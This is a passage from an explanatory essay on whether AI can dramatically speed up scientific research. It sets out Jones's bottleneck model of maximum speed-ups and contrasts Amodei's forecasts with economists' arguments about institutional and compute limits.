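Benjamin Jones, who also studied the ages of great inventors, has worked out how far AI could speed up research if some tasks remain with people. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, progress depends on a kind of average in which the slowest tasks count most. With the strength of bottlenecks he considers typical, and with labour taking two thirds of research spending, the limit is:

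maximum speed-up = 1 / (2/3 × share of human tasks that people still do)²

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 95% | 900 |

These limits apply even if AI and other machines become infinitely good at their tasks. In the top row, where those tasks are the ones machines already do, progress only a little more than doubles. Jones says, for example, that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him his whole lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much.

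He bases his typical strength on data about how human teammates' contributions combine. Machines' contributions might combine with people's differently, so the exact limits are uncertain. He expects enormous gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software, and perhaps only modest gains in drug development.

The table also shows why institutions could matter more in the future than they have so far. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks, and half of what remains is paperwork that a funder could abolish. Abolishing it would raise the limit fourfold, from 225 to 900. The same paperwork would matter little in a laboratory where people still did everything.

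Even software research may run into limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing as possible bottlenecks when AI improves AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how well extra researchers can substitute for computing in AI research. They substitute easily in one model, but achieve little without more computing in the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. How well they can substitute depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

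### Published forecasts

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies, and he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade.

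Two years later, part of Amodei's description of powerful AI has come true. He said it could prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. AI has since proved famous conjectures, and Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI converted to another programming language in under two weeks. But the agents that Epoch AI tested were still worse than human researchers at inventing training methods. The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast for biology begin only when powerful AI exists, so that period has barely started and the forecast hasn't failed.

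His argument is mostly about talent. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that a few people make many of these discoveries. Some could have been made much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. These examples are decent evidence that more and better researchers would help, but they leave out all the ideas that looked just as promising and failed.

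Even on the high estimate, escaping institutions would speed up biology only 1.36-fold, so Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on more and better researchers. In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up also requires AI to take over at least 53 percent of human research tasks, however clever the AI is. Jones replies to Amodei that if more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer, millions of geniuses won't produce a tenfold gain. Amodei expects AI to direct laboratory robots and people, and to find ways around obstacles over time, for example by inventing better disease models.

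In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), Tonetti and Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom, apply the same idea of weak links to the whole economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

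Other economists are less sure that bottlenecks will keep limiting growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. He points out that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI.

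Goldschlag and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argue that the bottleneck lies outside research. Goldschlag is one of the economists, along with Fort, who found that research spending still produces patents at a healthy rate. If researchers' efficiency wasn't the problem, Goldschlag and Ozimek argue, a large supply of AI geniuses might not bring a productivity boom. The share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 without such a boom. They suspect that ideas now spread more slowly between firms, that slower growth in the supply of labour has led to fewer new businesses, and that large incumbents use political connections to avoid competition. This is a good reason not to expect economic growth to track discoveries, but discoveries can still be valuable without faster growth, as a cure for a disease would be to patients.

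Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They cite Amodei's essay as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, since he lists several, including clinical trial rules. They are right that analysis should start with naming a bottleneck. They would next ask whether drug testing can be made faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

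All these writers could accept the same estimates of how much institutions slow research today. They disagree about how much of the work of getting from a question to a useful result will still be limited by the speed of people, organisations and living cells, and how quickly that part will shrink. Amodei expects AI to work around most of it within a decade. Jones and Tonetti expect the slow parts to dominate for much longer, Kapoor and colleagues think institutions have to change first, and Goldschlag and Ozimek think much of the delay comes after the discovery.

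Clinical trials would be a good test of this. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through development in about a year. In the nine heart trials that Goyal and colleagues studied, the typical hospital or clinic needed 255 days just to enrol its first patient.
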